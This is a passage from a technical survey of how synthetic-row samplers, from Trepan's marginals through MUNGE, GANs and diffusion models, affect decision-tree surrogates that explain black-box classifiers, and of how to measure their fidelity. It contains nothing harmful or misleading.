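In the example, a row whose three readings agree gets a weight of 0.95/0.25 = 3.8, and any other row gets 0.05/0.75 = 1/15. The weighted fidelity of the tree on *C* is 0.25 × 3.8 + 0.375 × 1/15 = 97.5%. For the tree on *A*<sub>1</sub> it is 0.125 × 3.8 + 0.75 × 1/15 = 52.5%. A learner that uses the weights therefore picks the tree on *C*, which is the right one, from the same synthetic rows.

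The weights are hard to find. The analyst knows *Q*, having built it, but *P* is the joint distribution that the marginal sampler was meant to avoid estimating. An analyst with a good model of *P* could sample from it directly and would not need weights. For continuous features, the weight is exactly the copula density *c* in Sklar's formula. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* warns that estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other tends to perform poorly, and recommends estimating the ratio directly. This avoids one source of error, but the estimate still depends on the few real rows available.

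Even correct weights can make the sample behave like a much smaller one when a few rows carry most of the weight. A common approximation divides the number of rows by the average squared weight, which is 3.61 in the example, so 10,000 weighted rows are equivalent to about 2,800 rows drawn from *P*. If a data set contains several unrelated groups of this kind, their averages multiply. With five such groups, 10,000 weighted rows would be equivalent to about 16. Weighting is therefore least practical for data with many strong dependences, where the plain sampler's distribution is also furthest from *P*.

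### A test for dependence

An analyst can check whether this is likely to be a problem by training a classifier to tell real rows from an equal number of synthetic ones. The idea comes from Breiman and Cutler's work on random forests. Liaw and Wiener (2002), in *Classification and Regression by randomForest*, describe it as a trick for using a forest on data without classes. They used it to measure the similarity between rows by how often two rows end up in the same leaf. With measurements of crabs, this measure separated the two colour forms fairly well, although the forest was never given the colours.

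For testing dependence, the important output is the forest's accuracy on rows it was not trained on. If the features are independent, real and synthetic rows have the same distribution, and no classifier can expect to be right more than half the time. Otherwise the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + (total variation distance)/2

In the worked example, the best rule answers "real" whenever the three readings agree. It is right for 95% of the real rows and 75% of the synthetic ones, or 85% on average, which matches 1/2 + 0.70/2.

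Liaw and Wiener also mention drawing the synthetic rows uniformly within each feature's range. Such rows don't work for this test, because the forest could separate real rows from synthetic ones by their marginals even if the features were independent.

The classifier must be able to combine features, because real and synthetic rows have identical marginals and no single-feature test can separate them at the root of a tree. In the example, splitting on *A*<sub>1</sub> leaves an equal mix of real and synthetic rows on both sides, and only the next test, on *A*<sub>2</sub> or *A*<sub>3</sub>, begins to separate them. A tree learner that stops when no test shows an immediate gain would fail to detect the dependence between the features. A forest usually detects it, because it grows its trees to full depth whether or not the first tests are useful.

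In the tutorial *arfpy* (2023), a forest distinguished real rows from rows sampled from the marginals with an accuracy of 0.82. Rearranging the formula gives a total variation distance of at least 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, apart from sampling error. This is a minimum because a better classifier might have been more accurate. For the same reason, an accuracy near one half doesn't prove that the features are independent, particularly with only a few hundred real rows.

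High accuracy doesn't prove that the sampler will harm the surrogate, either. If the oracle in the example always answered *C*, the forest could still reach 85%, but the sampler would do no harm. The test works as a warning, and the same forest can supply rough weights. If the forest gives a row a probability *r* of being real, the estimated weight is *r*/(1 − *r*). For rows with three matching readings, the ideal *r* is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.25) = 0.79, which gives 3.8 as before. The estimates become unreliable as *r* approaches 1, because the weight grows without limit.

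Watson, Kapar and colleagues (2022) use the test to build a sampler in *Adversarial Random Forests for Density Estimation and Generative Modeling*. They train a forest to tell real rows from rows sampled from the marginals, then draw new rows from the marginals within its leaves and train another forest to tell those from the real ones. They repeat this until the forest does no better than chance. The features are then approximately independent within each leaf, so the product of local marginals describes the data well.

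The procedure resembles Trepan's local marginals, but Trepan chooses its splits to separate the oracle's classes, whereas Watson and colleagues choose theirs to remove dependence. They point out that splits chosen for prediction can miss dependences, the same weakness that limits CMM's sampler. Their method needs deep trees or many rounds of training when the dependences are strong or complex, though they found that a single round was often enough. The deep trees only generate rows, so they do not lengthen the explanation, which comes from a separate, small surrogate tree.

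In the *arfpy* example, the forest's accuracy at telling real rows from synthetic ones fell from 0.82 to 0.36 after one round. That is suspiciously low, since reversing its answers would give 0.64. This is probably because some leaves contain few real rows, so the sampler produces near-copies of them. A real row left out of training then lies close to a copy labelled "synthetic", and the forest misclassifies it. If so, the new rows preserve the dependences partly by repeating the data, which gives the oracle fewer new cases to label.

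### What independence buys

Independence makes the mathematics of learning much easier. Under a product distribution, the probability of a feature's value doesn't depend on the rest of the row, so changing one feature gives another row that the sampler could have drawn. A learner can therefore measure a feature's effect by changing it and querying the oracle again. To study *k* yes-or-no features together, it can try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> settings while holding the other features fixed. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) uses queries of this kind, which change only a few features of a randomly drawn row, to learn decision trees under uniform and product distributions. When features depend on one another, many of the altered rows would never occur in the population, so averages over them would not describe it.

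The guarantees usually follow the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning model. The learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of rows drawn from a given distribution. If the target is the oracle, the guaranteed fidelity is 1 − ε. A proper learner must also return a decision tree, as a readable surrogate requires.

Several theorems cover proper learning with queries when all features are yes-or-no and every row is equally likely. Let *n* be the number of features and *s* the size of the target tree. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in *n* and *s*<sup>log(*s*/ε) log(1/ε)</sup>. Blanc and Lange (2022), in *Open Problem*, report an improvement to *n*<sup>*O*(log log *n*)</sup>, which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, and ask whether a polynomial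 algorithm exists. These results describe growth rates, and the 2019 expression does not predict actual running times. With base-2 logarithms, 16 leaves and ε = 0.05, *s*<sup>log(*s*/ε) log(1/ε)</sup> is about 10<sup>43</sup>.

Both results assume that the target is itself a tree of size *s*, which an ensemble rarely is for any readable *s*. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and aims for a tree nearly as good as the best one of the permitted size, which Craven considered the right measure of success for explaining a black box. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) cites an agnostic query learner for the uniform distribution and adds an initial test of whether the rows look sufficiently uniform. The guarantee holds whenever the rows pass. The running time is (*n*/ε)<sup>*O*(log(*s*/ε))</sup>, apart from a factor that depends on δ. Real patient records with strong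 correlations would probably fail the test, but the analyst would at least get a warning instead of an invalid guarantee.

Other theorems don't require independence, but they have other limits. Craven discusses T2, an agnostic learner for trees with two levels of tests that works for any distribution. Its extension to *d* levels takes time proportional to *n*<sup>*d*</sup>*m*<sup>*d*−1</sup> log *m* for *m* rows. With 13 features, 10,000 rows and three levels, that is a few trillion steps. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) adapts PAC learning to replacing a trained model with a simpler one. Its algorithms extract decision trees efficiently from neural networks, but they use the network's weights, which Trepan is designed not to use.

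Craven also describes an algorithm by Bshouty that learns any function a small decision tree can represent, provided that all features are yes-or-no. Besides ordinary queries, it uses equivalence queries, in which the learner submits a complete candidate and receives either confirmation or a row on which the candidate is wrong. An ensemble can't answer equivalence queries, but comparing the candidate with the ensemble on random rows is a good substitute. A candidate with fidelity below 95% would have less than a 1% chance of matching the ensemble on all of 90 random rows. The algorithm produces a circuit of ANDs and ORs instead of a tree, and the circuit may be large even when a small tree would be a close approximation.

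Those 90 rows establish fidelity only for the distribution they come from. Craven acknowledges that this limits how far the theorems apply to Trepan, because PAC guarantees require rows from the true distribution and Trepan draws most of its rows from an estimate. A large store of unlabelled real rows would meet the requirement. Without one, a learner can satisfy its theorem and still return a poor explanation. In the worked example, the tree on *A*<sub>1</sub> is the best one-test tree under *Q*, but it matches the oracle on barely half of the real patients.

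## How much the choice of sampler has mattered in experiments

To test Trepan's sampler, Craven compared four versions of the algorithm on the six tasks in his thesis. The standard version switches to local marginals depending on the results of its statistical tests. The second always used global marginals. The third drew values uniformly, regardless of how rare they were in the data. The fourth grew the tree from the training rows alone, with the network's labels in place of the true classes. Craven let the trees grow to 31 internal nodes and measured fidelity on held-out real rows after each new node.

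Local and global marginals gave nearly indistinguishable results on every task. The table shows how the other two versions compared with the standard one.

| Task | Uniform sampling | No synthetic rows |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Considerably worse | Clearly worse |
| Word stress | Considerably worse | Clearly worse |
| Telephone faults | Considerably worse, with the largest drop | Considerably better |
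| Promoters | No marked difference | Clearly worse |
| Protein coding | No marked difference | Little difference |
| Voting | No marked difference | Little difference |

Uniform sampling makes Trepan refine its tree in regions where real rows seldom occur. Uniform sampling probably does little harm when no feature has rare values, as with the four DNA letters in the promoter task or the yes-or-no votes in Congress.

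Without synthetic rows, the heart-disease and promoter trees often lost fidelity as they grew, because their later tests were based on very few rows. Synthetic rows made little difference on the protein-coding task, which Craven attributed to the very large training sets.

On the telephone task, where the oracle was an ensemble of 20 networks, dropping the synthetic rows raised the tree's fidelity to the ensemble from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven's explanation was that the synthetic rows misled the tree because the sampler ignores the many known dependences among the features.

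Dropping the synthetic rows changes both the number of rows the tree learns from and their distribution. On heart disease, the benefit of having more rows outweighed any harm from the missing dependence between features, but a sampler that kept the dependence might have done better still. On the telephone task, the tree did better with fewer rows, so the number of rows can't explain the result and the distribution probably does.

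Comparing the marginals with the uniform version doesn't test whether dependence between features matters, because both ignore it. The comparison of local and global marginals does bear on that question, but Craven offered two possible explanations for the result. Either local marginals don't describe the data any better, or a better description doesn't help. The first explanation is more plausible for the telephone task, since real rows helped there and local marginals did not.

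The telephone task was also the only one of the six that used an ensemble as the oracle. With only one case, we can't tell whether the ensemble contributed to the problem or whether it would have occurred with any oracle given those features.

### Altering real rows

A sampler can keep some of the dependence between features by starting from real rows and changing only part of each. The sampler associated with Breiman and Shang's born-again trees of 1996 copies a random real row, then goes through its features one by one, replacing each value with probability *p* by that feature's value from another randomly chosen row. Like Trepan, the method produces a single readable tree.

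The sampler draws each replacement from that feature's marginal, so the marginals stay the same. It preserves the covariance between two features only if it keeps both values, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)². The table applies this to two earlier examples: the 300 patients of whom 140 both smoke and cough, and the three blood-pressure readings that agree in 95% of real rows. The last column assumes 13 features, as in the heart-disease data.

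| *p* | Covariance kept | Smoke and cough | Three readings agree | Rows with no value replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 47% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 43% | 82% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 37% | 64% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% | 43% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

At *p* = 0 the sampler only repeats real rows, and at *p* = 1 it is the plain sampler. Values in between produce new rows but lose some of the dependence between features. This loss need not be harmful. In the blood-pressure example, a surrogate limited to one test picks the right feature as long as the readings agree in more than half of the synthetic rows, which holds for any *p* below about 0.40.

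Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compared three samplers for compressing large ensembles into fast models that need little storage. The first drew each feature independently from its marginal. The second, naive Bayes estimation, modeled the data as a mixture of groups, with features independent within each group. The third was their own method, MUNGE, which they recommended. Their small models were neural networks, so the comparison concerns compression rather than readable surrogates.

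MUNGE exchanges values between similar rows:

1. Take a real row and find its nearest neighbour among the other real rows.
2. Go through the features. With probability *p*, exchange the two rows' values. Categorical values swap places unchanged. For a numerical feature, each row gets a draw from a bell curve centred on the other row's value, with a width equal to the gap between the two values divided by a setting *s*.
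3. Do this for every real row, and repeat the whole pass until there are enough synthetic rows.

If one patient has a cholesterol of 240, the neighbour has 260 and *s* is 2, the first patient's new value comes from a bell curve centred on 260 with a standard deviation of 10.

MUNGE usually loses less dependence than replacement from random rows because the two patients resemble each other. Consider two categorical features. After the exchange, both values in a row come from the same patient with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*², and from different patients with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *c* is the covariance within a row and *c*′ the covariance between one patient's first feature and the neighbour's second, the new covariance is roughly

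[(1 − *p*)² + *p*²] *c* + 2*p*(1 − *p*) *c*′

With *p* = 0.25 and *c*′ at 90% of *c*, about 96% of the covariance remains, compared with 56% in the table above. If the neighbours were no more alike than two random patients, *c*′ would be zero and only 63% would remain. MUNGE therefore depends on finding close neighbours, which is hard when there are many features and few rows. *Model Compression and MUNGE* tests the method on wine data and warns that the synthetic rows are very sensitive to *p* and *s*.

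Zhou and Hooker's sampler copies real rows and adds noise, changing a categorical value to a neighbouring category with a small probability. Deeper in the tree, it copies only the real rows that reached the node and checks that the noisy versions still satisfy the tests on the path. This resembles Trepan's local marginals, except that it copies whole rows. The drawback is that if 34 patients reach a node, every synthetic patient there is a slight variation on one of those 34.

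The approach comes from Gibbons and colleagues, who had replaced a forest that used an 82-question depression survey with a single tree. A patient answers about seven questions on average to reach a leaf.

### Groups with independent features

The mixture model in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* is another compromise, because differences between its groups can reproduce some of the dependence between features.

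Two groups are enough for smoking and coughing. Half of the patients go in a group where 96.5% smoke and 96.5% cough, independently of each other, and the other half go in a group where both rates are 3.5%. Overall, 47% have both, 47% have neither, and 3% have each one alone, just as in the real data. More complicated dependence needs more groups, and each group needs enough patients to estimate its distributions. The paper's main experiment, on diabetes risk, had 384 features, so each group requires estimating 768 means and variances, and there were only 404 training patients.

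The fitted models were small trees, so this is a test of readable surrogates. The table compares them with CART trees, which were fitted without synthetic rows. The score is *F*<sub>1</sub>, with the oracle's classes treated as the truth. If the tree and the oracle both classify *a* rows as positive, and only one of them classifies another *b* rows as positive, *F*<sub>1</sub> is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b*). A perfect match scores 1.

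| Data set | Rows | Oracle | Tree with synthetic rows | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | Forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

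The trees with synthetic rows did better every time. The largest gain was on the prostate cancer data with a forest as the oracle, which fits the idea that synthetic rows matter most when real ones are scarce. But with the neural network as the oracle, the gain on the same 97 patients was only about two points.

The paper's trees also outperformed born-again trees at every tree size. Both methods drew from the same mixture, so the comparison did not test different ways of modelling dependence. To get rows for a node, the new method uses truncation, while the born-again version uses rejection sampling, which leaves few rows for the deeper nodes.

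The choice of sampler affected reproducibility more than it affected the fidelity shown in the table. In ten repeated runs with 2,000 rows, two trees from the new method agreed on 52% of their tests on average, compared with 22% for the born-again method. With 20,000 rows, the figures were 67% and 25%. An analyst who keeps rejection sampling and draws ten times as many rows may therefore gain very little reproducibility.

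### Rows from a generative network

By 2018, researchers could train neural networks to produce new rows. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into synthetic rows, and the discriminator classifies rows as real or synthetic. Ideally, training continues until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them. This resembles the forest test for dependence from the previous section, except that the discriminator's results are also used to train the generator.

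Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to compress an ensemble of 500 trees into a single tree. There were nine synthetic rows for every training row, and the single tree learned to predict the ensemble's probability for each row instead of the winning class. The table gives the single tree's performance on held-out data, measured against the true classes. The score is accuracy for the Higgs data, which record particle collisions, and AUC for the other datasets. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

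| Data set | Training rows | Ensemble | Tree on true classes | Ensemble's labels, training rows | Ensemble's labels, MUNGE rows | Ensemble's labels, GAN rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 1,000 | 66.4% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| Higgs | 100,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 69.6% |
| Gamma telescope | 10,000 | 0.935 | 0.785 | 0.895 | 0.909 | 0.918 |
| Web pages | 5,000 | 0.889 | 0.731 | 0.856 | 0.878 | 0.882 |

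(For the larger Higgs sample, the paper's text gives 68.5% for the GAN rows instead of 69.6%.)

The GAN rows gave the best tree each time, even though MUNGE had an advantage, since the table reports its best result from all the settings that Liu and colleagues tried. Still, MUNGE achieved more than half of the GAN's improvement over the training rows on everything except the larger Higgs sample, and 85% of it on the web pages. Much of the benefit therefore came from having plausible new rows at all, which a far simpler sampler could provide.

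The single trees were about as deep as those in the ensemble. A tree fitted to tens of thousands of rows without a size limit is much faster than 500 such trees, but it is too large to read as an explanation. High scores in this table also don't prove high fidelity, because they measure agreement with the true classes rather than with the ensemble.

Relabelling the training rows in the Higgs experiment raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which also points to a problem with training rows that is specific to ensembles. With bagging, each training row is in the samples of about 63% of the trees, and a fully grown tree repeats the class of every row in its sample. A vote of 500 such trees therefore gives nearly every training row its true class, even where the ensemble would misclassify a similar new case. Fitting a tree to these votes is almost the same as fitting it to the original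 data. The ensemble's probabilities contain somewhat more information, which may be why relabelling helped more with AUC, a score that depends on ranking.

Synthetic rows avoid this problem if they differ enough from the training rows. Copies with very little noise added are too similar, which is another reason to avoid a very small *p* or a very narrow kernel.

### Tests from 2026

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, fitted if-then rules to a neural network on three sets of medical data. Their method keeps a population of rule sets, recombines and mutates them, and favours those that agree with the network. In one experiment, they trained the rule sets on real rows with the network's labels. In another, they used the same number of rows but drew every value at random within the feature's observed range, to simulate no longer having the original data.

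The next table shows how often the rules predicted the true class for held-out patients with no extreme values, averaged over three splits of the patients.

| Data set | Rules from real rows | Rules from random rows |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 92.8% | 87.8% |
| Heart disease | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Diabetes | 71.8% | 70.2% |

Kodavanti and colleagues also tested patients with extreme values. Across both kinds of patients, all three data sets and all three divisions, the random rows gave lower accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons and the same in the other. Their explanation is that the network behaves badly where it had little training data, and random rows make the rules describe those regions.

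This comparison used equal numbers of rows, so it is cleaner than Craven's test without synthetic rows. But drawing random values within a range changes the marginals as well as the dependence, so the comparison can't isolate the harm done by independence. The scores also measure accuracy, not fidelity. Accuracy can stand in for fidelity in one division of the breast-cancer data, because the network classified every non-extreme test patient correctly. There, the rules agreed with the network on 94.7% of patients after learning from real rows and 92.7% after learning from random ones.

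These rules have a readable form, but they are probably too long to read easily. In both experiments, the search rewarded only agreement with the network. With real rows, the average rule set had between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the data. A version of the search that also rewarded brevity reduced this to between 2 and 14, but the experiment with random rows did not use it.

The samplers in Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, are much more modern. The oracle is a tabular foundation model, a large network that has learned from many tables and predicts a new row by reading a labelled table alongside it. Such models are accurate but slow, so Qin and colleagues train smaller ones to imitate them. They compared four sources of synthetic rows:

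- a simple copula;
- CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables;
- TabDiff, a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into rows step by step;
- TabPFGen, which uses a foundation model to generate rows without separate training on each table.

In the first stage, the small model learned only from synthetic rows, up to 40 for every real one. Adding rows helped at first, then performance levelled off at a value that depended on the sampler. With TabPFGen on two-class tasks, going from 1 to 10 synthetic rows per real row raised AUC by 0.98 points on average (a point is 0.01), and going from 10 to 40 added only 0.29. The copula generally did worst. With two of the three foundation models as the oracle, its rows were often less useful than the real rows alone, however many it produced.

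Qin and colleagues derive a bound with the same shape. The error it allows includes

*B* × TV(*P*, *Q*) + 2*C*/√*M*

where TV is the total variation distance between real and synthetic rows, *M* is the number of synthetic rows, *B* depends on the largest possible loss and *C* on the flexibility of the small model. Quadrupling *M* halves the second term but leaves the first alone. The first term plays the same part as the limit on fidelity in the previous section. For a readable surrogate, *C* should be small because a short tree is not very flexible. If the bound is any guide, extra rows stop helping sooner for such a tree, and the quality of the sampler matters more.

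In the second stage, the small model continued training on the real rows, using both the true classes and the oracle's predictions. This brought the four samplers much closer together. Their average results, measured against a strong conventional model, were then within half an AUC point of each other on both two-class and multiclass tasks. A final round on real rows can therefore make up for much of a sampler's weakness, though Qin and colleagues found that it doesn't always correct a model that learned badly in the first stage.

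An oracle tends to repeat the classes of the rows it was trained on, so they also split the real rows into parts and labelled each part with an oracle trained only on the others. A forest could do something similar by counting, for each row, only the votes of trees whose samples left that row out. Each row's label would then come from a different third or so of the trees, so the labels would describe the whole ensemble only approximately.

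The small models in this study were neural networks and ensembles of trees, which are fast but not readable. Training only on synthetic rows hurt the ensembles more than the networks. With TabPFN as the oracle and two classes, ensembles trained this way scored more than 2.5 points below the same kind of ensemble trained directly on the true classes. After the second stage, they scored more than 1.3 points above it. A single tree has no direct equivalent of the second stage, because its early tests are hard to adjust once it has grown.

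*MotherTree* (2026) fits single trees to the predictions of TabPFN, as a baseline for a different method. The baseline uses no sampler. It copies each training row, gives the copy a class drawn at random from TabPFN's predicted probabilities, and adds the copies to the original rows, which keep their true classes. If TabPFN gives a patient a 60% chance of disease, the copy has a 60% chance of being labelled "disease". This random labelling restores some of the noise that an oracle's labels normally remove, and keeping the true classes pushes the tree toward accuracy instead of fidelity to TabPFN.

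### How researchers now measure a table generator

Many common checks on synthetic tables look at one column at a time, so they don't measure whether the dependence between columns is preserved. On the Adult income data, *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026) averaged the total variation distance between real and synthetic values across the categorical features. An independent sampler, which destroys all dependence between features, scored 0.0066, the best of six methods. CTGAN and TVAE, two neural generators that try to learn that dependence, scored 0.0806 and 0.1012, both more than ten times as high.

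Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025), in *TabStruct*, propose two measures that do account for dependence. The first uses conditional independence. Two features are conditionally independent if, once certain other features are known, neither gives further information about the other. For example, yellow fingers and lung disease may be related only because smoking causes both. If researchers know the causal structure of a data set, they can list which pairs of features should be conditionally independent and which should not, then count how many of these relationships appear to hold in the synthetic rows.

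For most real data nobody knows the structure, so the second measure, global utility, does without it. It takes each feature in turn as something to predict from all the others. One set of models learns this from real rows and another from synthetic rows, and both then make predictions for held-out real rows. For a categorical feature, the utility is

(accuracy after training on synthetic rows) / (accuracy after training on real rows)

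where accuracy is averaged over the categories so that each counts equally. For a numerical feature, the ratio is upside down because it uses prediction errors, where lower is better. Global utility is the average over all features, including the class.

When smoking and coughing are the only two features, a model trained on real rows predicts one from the other with 93% accuracy. A model trained on independently sampled rows does so with 50% accuracy, which is chance. The utility of each feature is then 0.50/0.93, or 0.54. Utility can therefore exceed one half even when the synthetic rows contain no dependence between the features.

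Jiang and colleagues compared 13 generators on 29 data sets. On the six with a known causal structure, global utility had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the first measure, compared with only 0.14 for local utility, which covers only the class and is the more usual test of synthetic data. The next table gives both utilities for seven of the generators on the other 23 data sets. Jiang and colleagues rescaled the scores between the best and worst performers, so they show relative standing and are not ratios like the 0.54 above.

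| Generator | Method | Local utility | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | Interpolates between similar real rows | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| TabDiff | Diffusion | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| TabSyn | Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| CTGAN | Adversarial network | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| TVAE | Compresses rows and reconstructs them | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial random forest | Local marginals in the leaves of a forest | 0.54 | 0.56 |
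| TabDDPM | Diffusion | 0.27 | 0.72 |

For a surrogate, global utility is more relevant than local utility. The generator needs to reproduce how the features go together in real rows, but it doesn't need to learn how the class depends on them, because the oracle supplies the class of each synthetic row. By that standard the three diffusion models are the best choice, and TabDDPM, which looks poor on local utility, is about as good as the other two. The adversarial random forest from the previous section is much simpler and does reasonably well.

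Global utility doesn't measure fidelity, because it gives every feature equal weight, while a surrogate's fidelity depends only on the features that the oracle or the surrogate uses. A generator could score well on average and still miss the one dependence that matters for the oracle.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabFORGE*, pretrained a diffusion model on many tables so that it can adapt to a new one, and tested it against 22 other methods on 45 data sets. They report that it preserves the dependence among features particularly well. Such a generator is attractive for a hospital with 300 patients, because it doesn't have to learn everything from those 300.

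### Isolating the effect of dependence

To measure how much independent sampling harms a readable surrogate, an experiment would have to change only the dependence between features and keep the number of rows and the marginals the same. The experiments above fall short of this in different ways.

| Comparison | Same number of rows | Same marginals | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craven, global marginals or uniform | Yes | No | Yes |
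| Craven, with or without synthetic rows | No | Roughly | Yes |
| Buciluǎ and colleagues, independent or MUNGE | Yes | Roughly | No |
| *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, mixture or real rows | No | Roughly | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, MUNGE or GAN | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Kodavanti and colleagues, real or random rows | Yes | No | In form |
| Qin and colleagues, four generators | Yes | Not necessarily | No |

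Craven's comparison of local and global marginals used readable trees and the same minimum number of rows. It is harder to classify because local marginals change both the dependence between features and the distribution of individual features at a node.

An analyst can run the missing experiment on any data set with a few lines of code. The analyst draws 10,000 rows from a good generator, then makes a second set by shuffling each column of the first separately, which keeps the size and the marginals exactly the same. The oracle labels both sets. The analyst then fits a tree of the same size to each set and compares the trees' fidelity on held-out real rows. If the tree from the shuffled rows does about as well, dependence between features hardly matters for that oracle and that size of tree, and the plain sampler is good enough. If it does much worse, the analyst can use the other tree,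 which is already fitted. The comparison measures only the effect of the dependence in the generated rows, so a poor generator could make the problem look smaller than it is.

### Unlabelled real rows

Liu and colleagues call fresh unlabelled rows from the original distribution the ideal data for training a small model to imitate a large one. The hospital could use records of patients who arrived after it trained the ensemble, or whose diagnosis is still uncertain. These rows have the right marginals and dependence without any modelling. The ensemble also wasn't trained on them, so its votes show how it classifies new patients.

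The rows must come from the population that the explanation is about. If that population is the patients of a general hospital, records from a specialist heart clinic would overrepresent severe cases, and a tree fitted to them could neglect ordinary patients. Borrowing records from elsewhere is also a choice of sampler, and their distribution may be as wrong as a synthetic one.

The other constraint is the number of real rows. For 1,000 of them to reach every node after five even splits, the hospital needs 32,000 at the root. Meeting Craven's minimum of 10,000 at each node would take 320,000. Splits are seldom even, so filling the smallest nodes would take more. Few hospitals have that many comparable patients, so the analyst will usually want synthetic rows for the lower part of the tree.

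Even a small number of unlabelled rows can help Trepan choose the first test in its tree. In the blood-pressure example, 300 real patients among 1,000 rows were slightly too few for it to choose the right one. About 60 more unlabelled patients would have been enough. With a minimum of 10,000 rows, Trepan would have needed about 3,300 more. Trepan suits this situation because it adds synthetic rows only where there are fewer real rows than the minimum. The unlabelled rows can also improve the synthetic ones, since both the marginals and more elaborate models of the features can be fitted without the true class.

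## Which rows fidelity should be measured on

Fidelity is the share of rows on which the tree agrees with the oracle, so it depends on which rows are used. In the blood-pressure example, the tree on *A*<sub>1</sub> agreed with the oracle on 87.5% of synthetic rows but on only 52.5% of real ones. Only the second figure measures how well the tree describes the ensemble's predictions for actual patients, which is what a doctor needs to know.

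*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) makes the choice of rows part of the definition of a good surrogate. The best surrogate *g* is the one that minimises

φ(*g*; *U*) + λψ(*g*)

where *U* is the "use set", the rows on which the surrogate has to be faithful. The first term measures how far the surrogate departs from the oracle on those rows, ψ measures its complexity (the depth of a tree, for example), and λ sets how much fidelity the analyst will give up for simplicity. Two analysts with the same oracle and the same λ may need different trees if they have different use sets.

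### Held-out real rows

Craven measured Trepan's fidelity on real rows that he had withheld from Trepan, for two reasons. Trepan couldn't have fitted its tree to those rows, so the fidelity estimate is unbiased. The rows also come from the true distribution, so each kind of row counts as often as it occurs. Other choices of rows lack at least one of these advantages.

| Test rows | New to the surrogate | Right frequencies |
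|---|---|---|
| Real rows used for fitting | No | Yes |
| Fresh synthetic rows | Yes | Only if the sampler gets the joint distribution right |
| Real rows from another population | Yes | Only for that population |
| Held-out real rows | Yes | Yes |

When the oracle is an ensemble, the test rows should also be excluded from its training data, because a forest's votes on its own training rows mostly match the true classes.

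There are few real rows, so fidelity measured on them is imprecise. If the tree agrees with the ensemble on 27 of 30 held-out patients, its fidelity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. Testing on each tenth of the 303 patients in turn would narrow this to about 86% to 93%. But the result would be an average over ten trees, each fitted to a different ensemble, and the hospital will read only one tree. With 10,000 synthetic rows, the interval would extend about 0.6 points either side of the estimate, but the estimate would be of fidelity on synthetic patients.

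Fresh synthetic rows are still useful for finding the cause of low fidelity. If fidelity is 80% on both synthetic and real rows, the tree is probably too small or was trained on too few rows. If it is 95% on synthetic rows and 80% on real ones, the tree fits the synthetic data well, and the problem is more likely the sampler.

### Lopsided classes

Suppose the ensemble predicts disease for 50 of 1,000 test patients. A surrogate that always predicts "healthy" has 95% fidelity but explains nothing. A tree that predicts disease for 40 of those 50, and for 40 patients the ensemble predicts are healthy, also has 95% fidelity, because it differs from the ensemble on 50 patients.

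Balanced fidelity separates the two. It is the fidelity among rows that the oracle puts in each class, averaged over the classes. Cohen's kappa is another common correction. If *F* is the fidelity, and the oracle and the surrogate put shares *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> of the rows in class *i*, then

κ = (*F* − *C*)/(1 − *C*), with *C* = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*q*<sub>*i*</sub>

*C* is the agreement expected if the two models assigned classes independently. For the tree with false alarms, *C* is 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.878, so κ is 0.072/0.122, or 0.59. The *F*<sub>1</sub> score from the previous section also works here because it ignores the rows that both models classify as healthy.

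| Surrogate | Fidelity | Balanced fidelity | Kappa | *F*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "healthy" | 95% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 misses, 40 false alarms | 95% | 88% | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The corrections behave differently when the population changes. Suppose the same tree is used at a heart clinic where the ensemble predicts disease for half the patients, and the tree's rates of misses and false alarms stay the same. Its plain fidelity falls from 95% to 88%, kappa rises from 0.59 to 0.76, and balanced fidelity doesn't change. An analyst comparing real rows with synthetic ones should therefore look at balanced fidelity as well, since independent sampling can change how often the ensemble predicts each class.

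For an oracle that outputs a number, such as a risk of disease, the usual measure is

*R*² = 1 − E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²]/Var(*f*(*x*))

where *f* is the oracle and *g* the surrogate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses it to score linear surrogates of neural networks. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the oracle's average scores 0. As with fidelity, a high score says nothing about accuracy. One of Eshbaugh's surrogates had an *R*² of 0.92 with a network that predicted medical costs but only 0.67 with the costs themselves, while a linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78.

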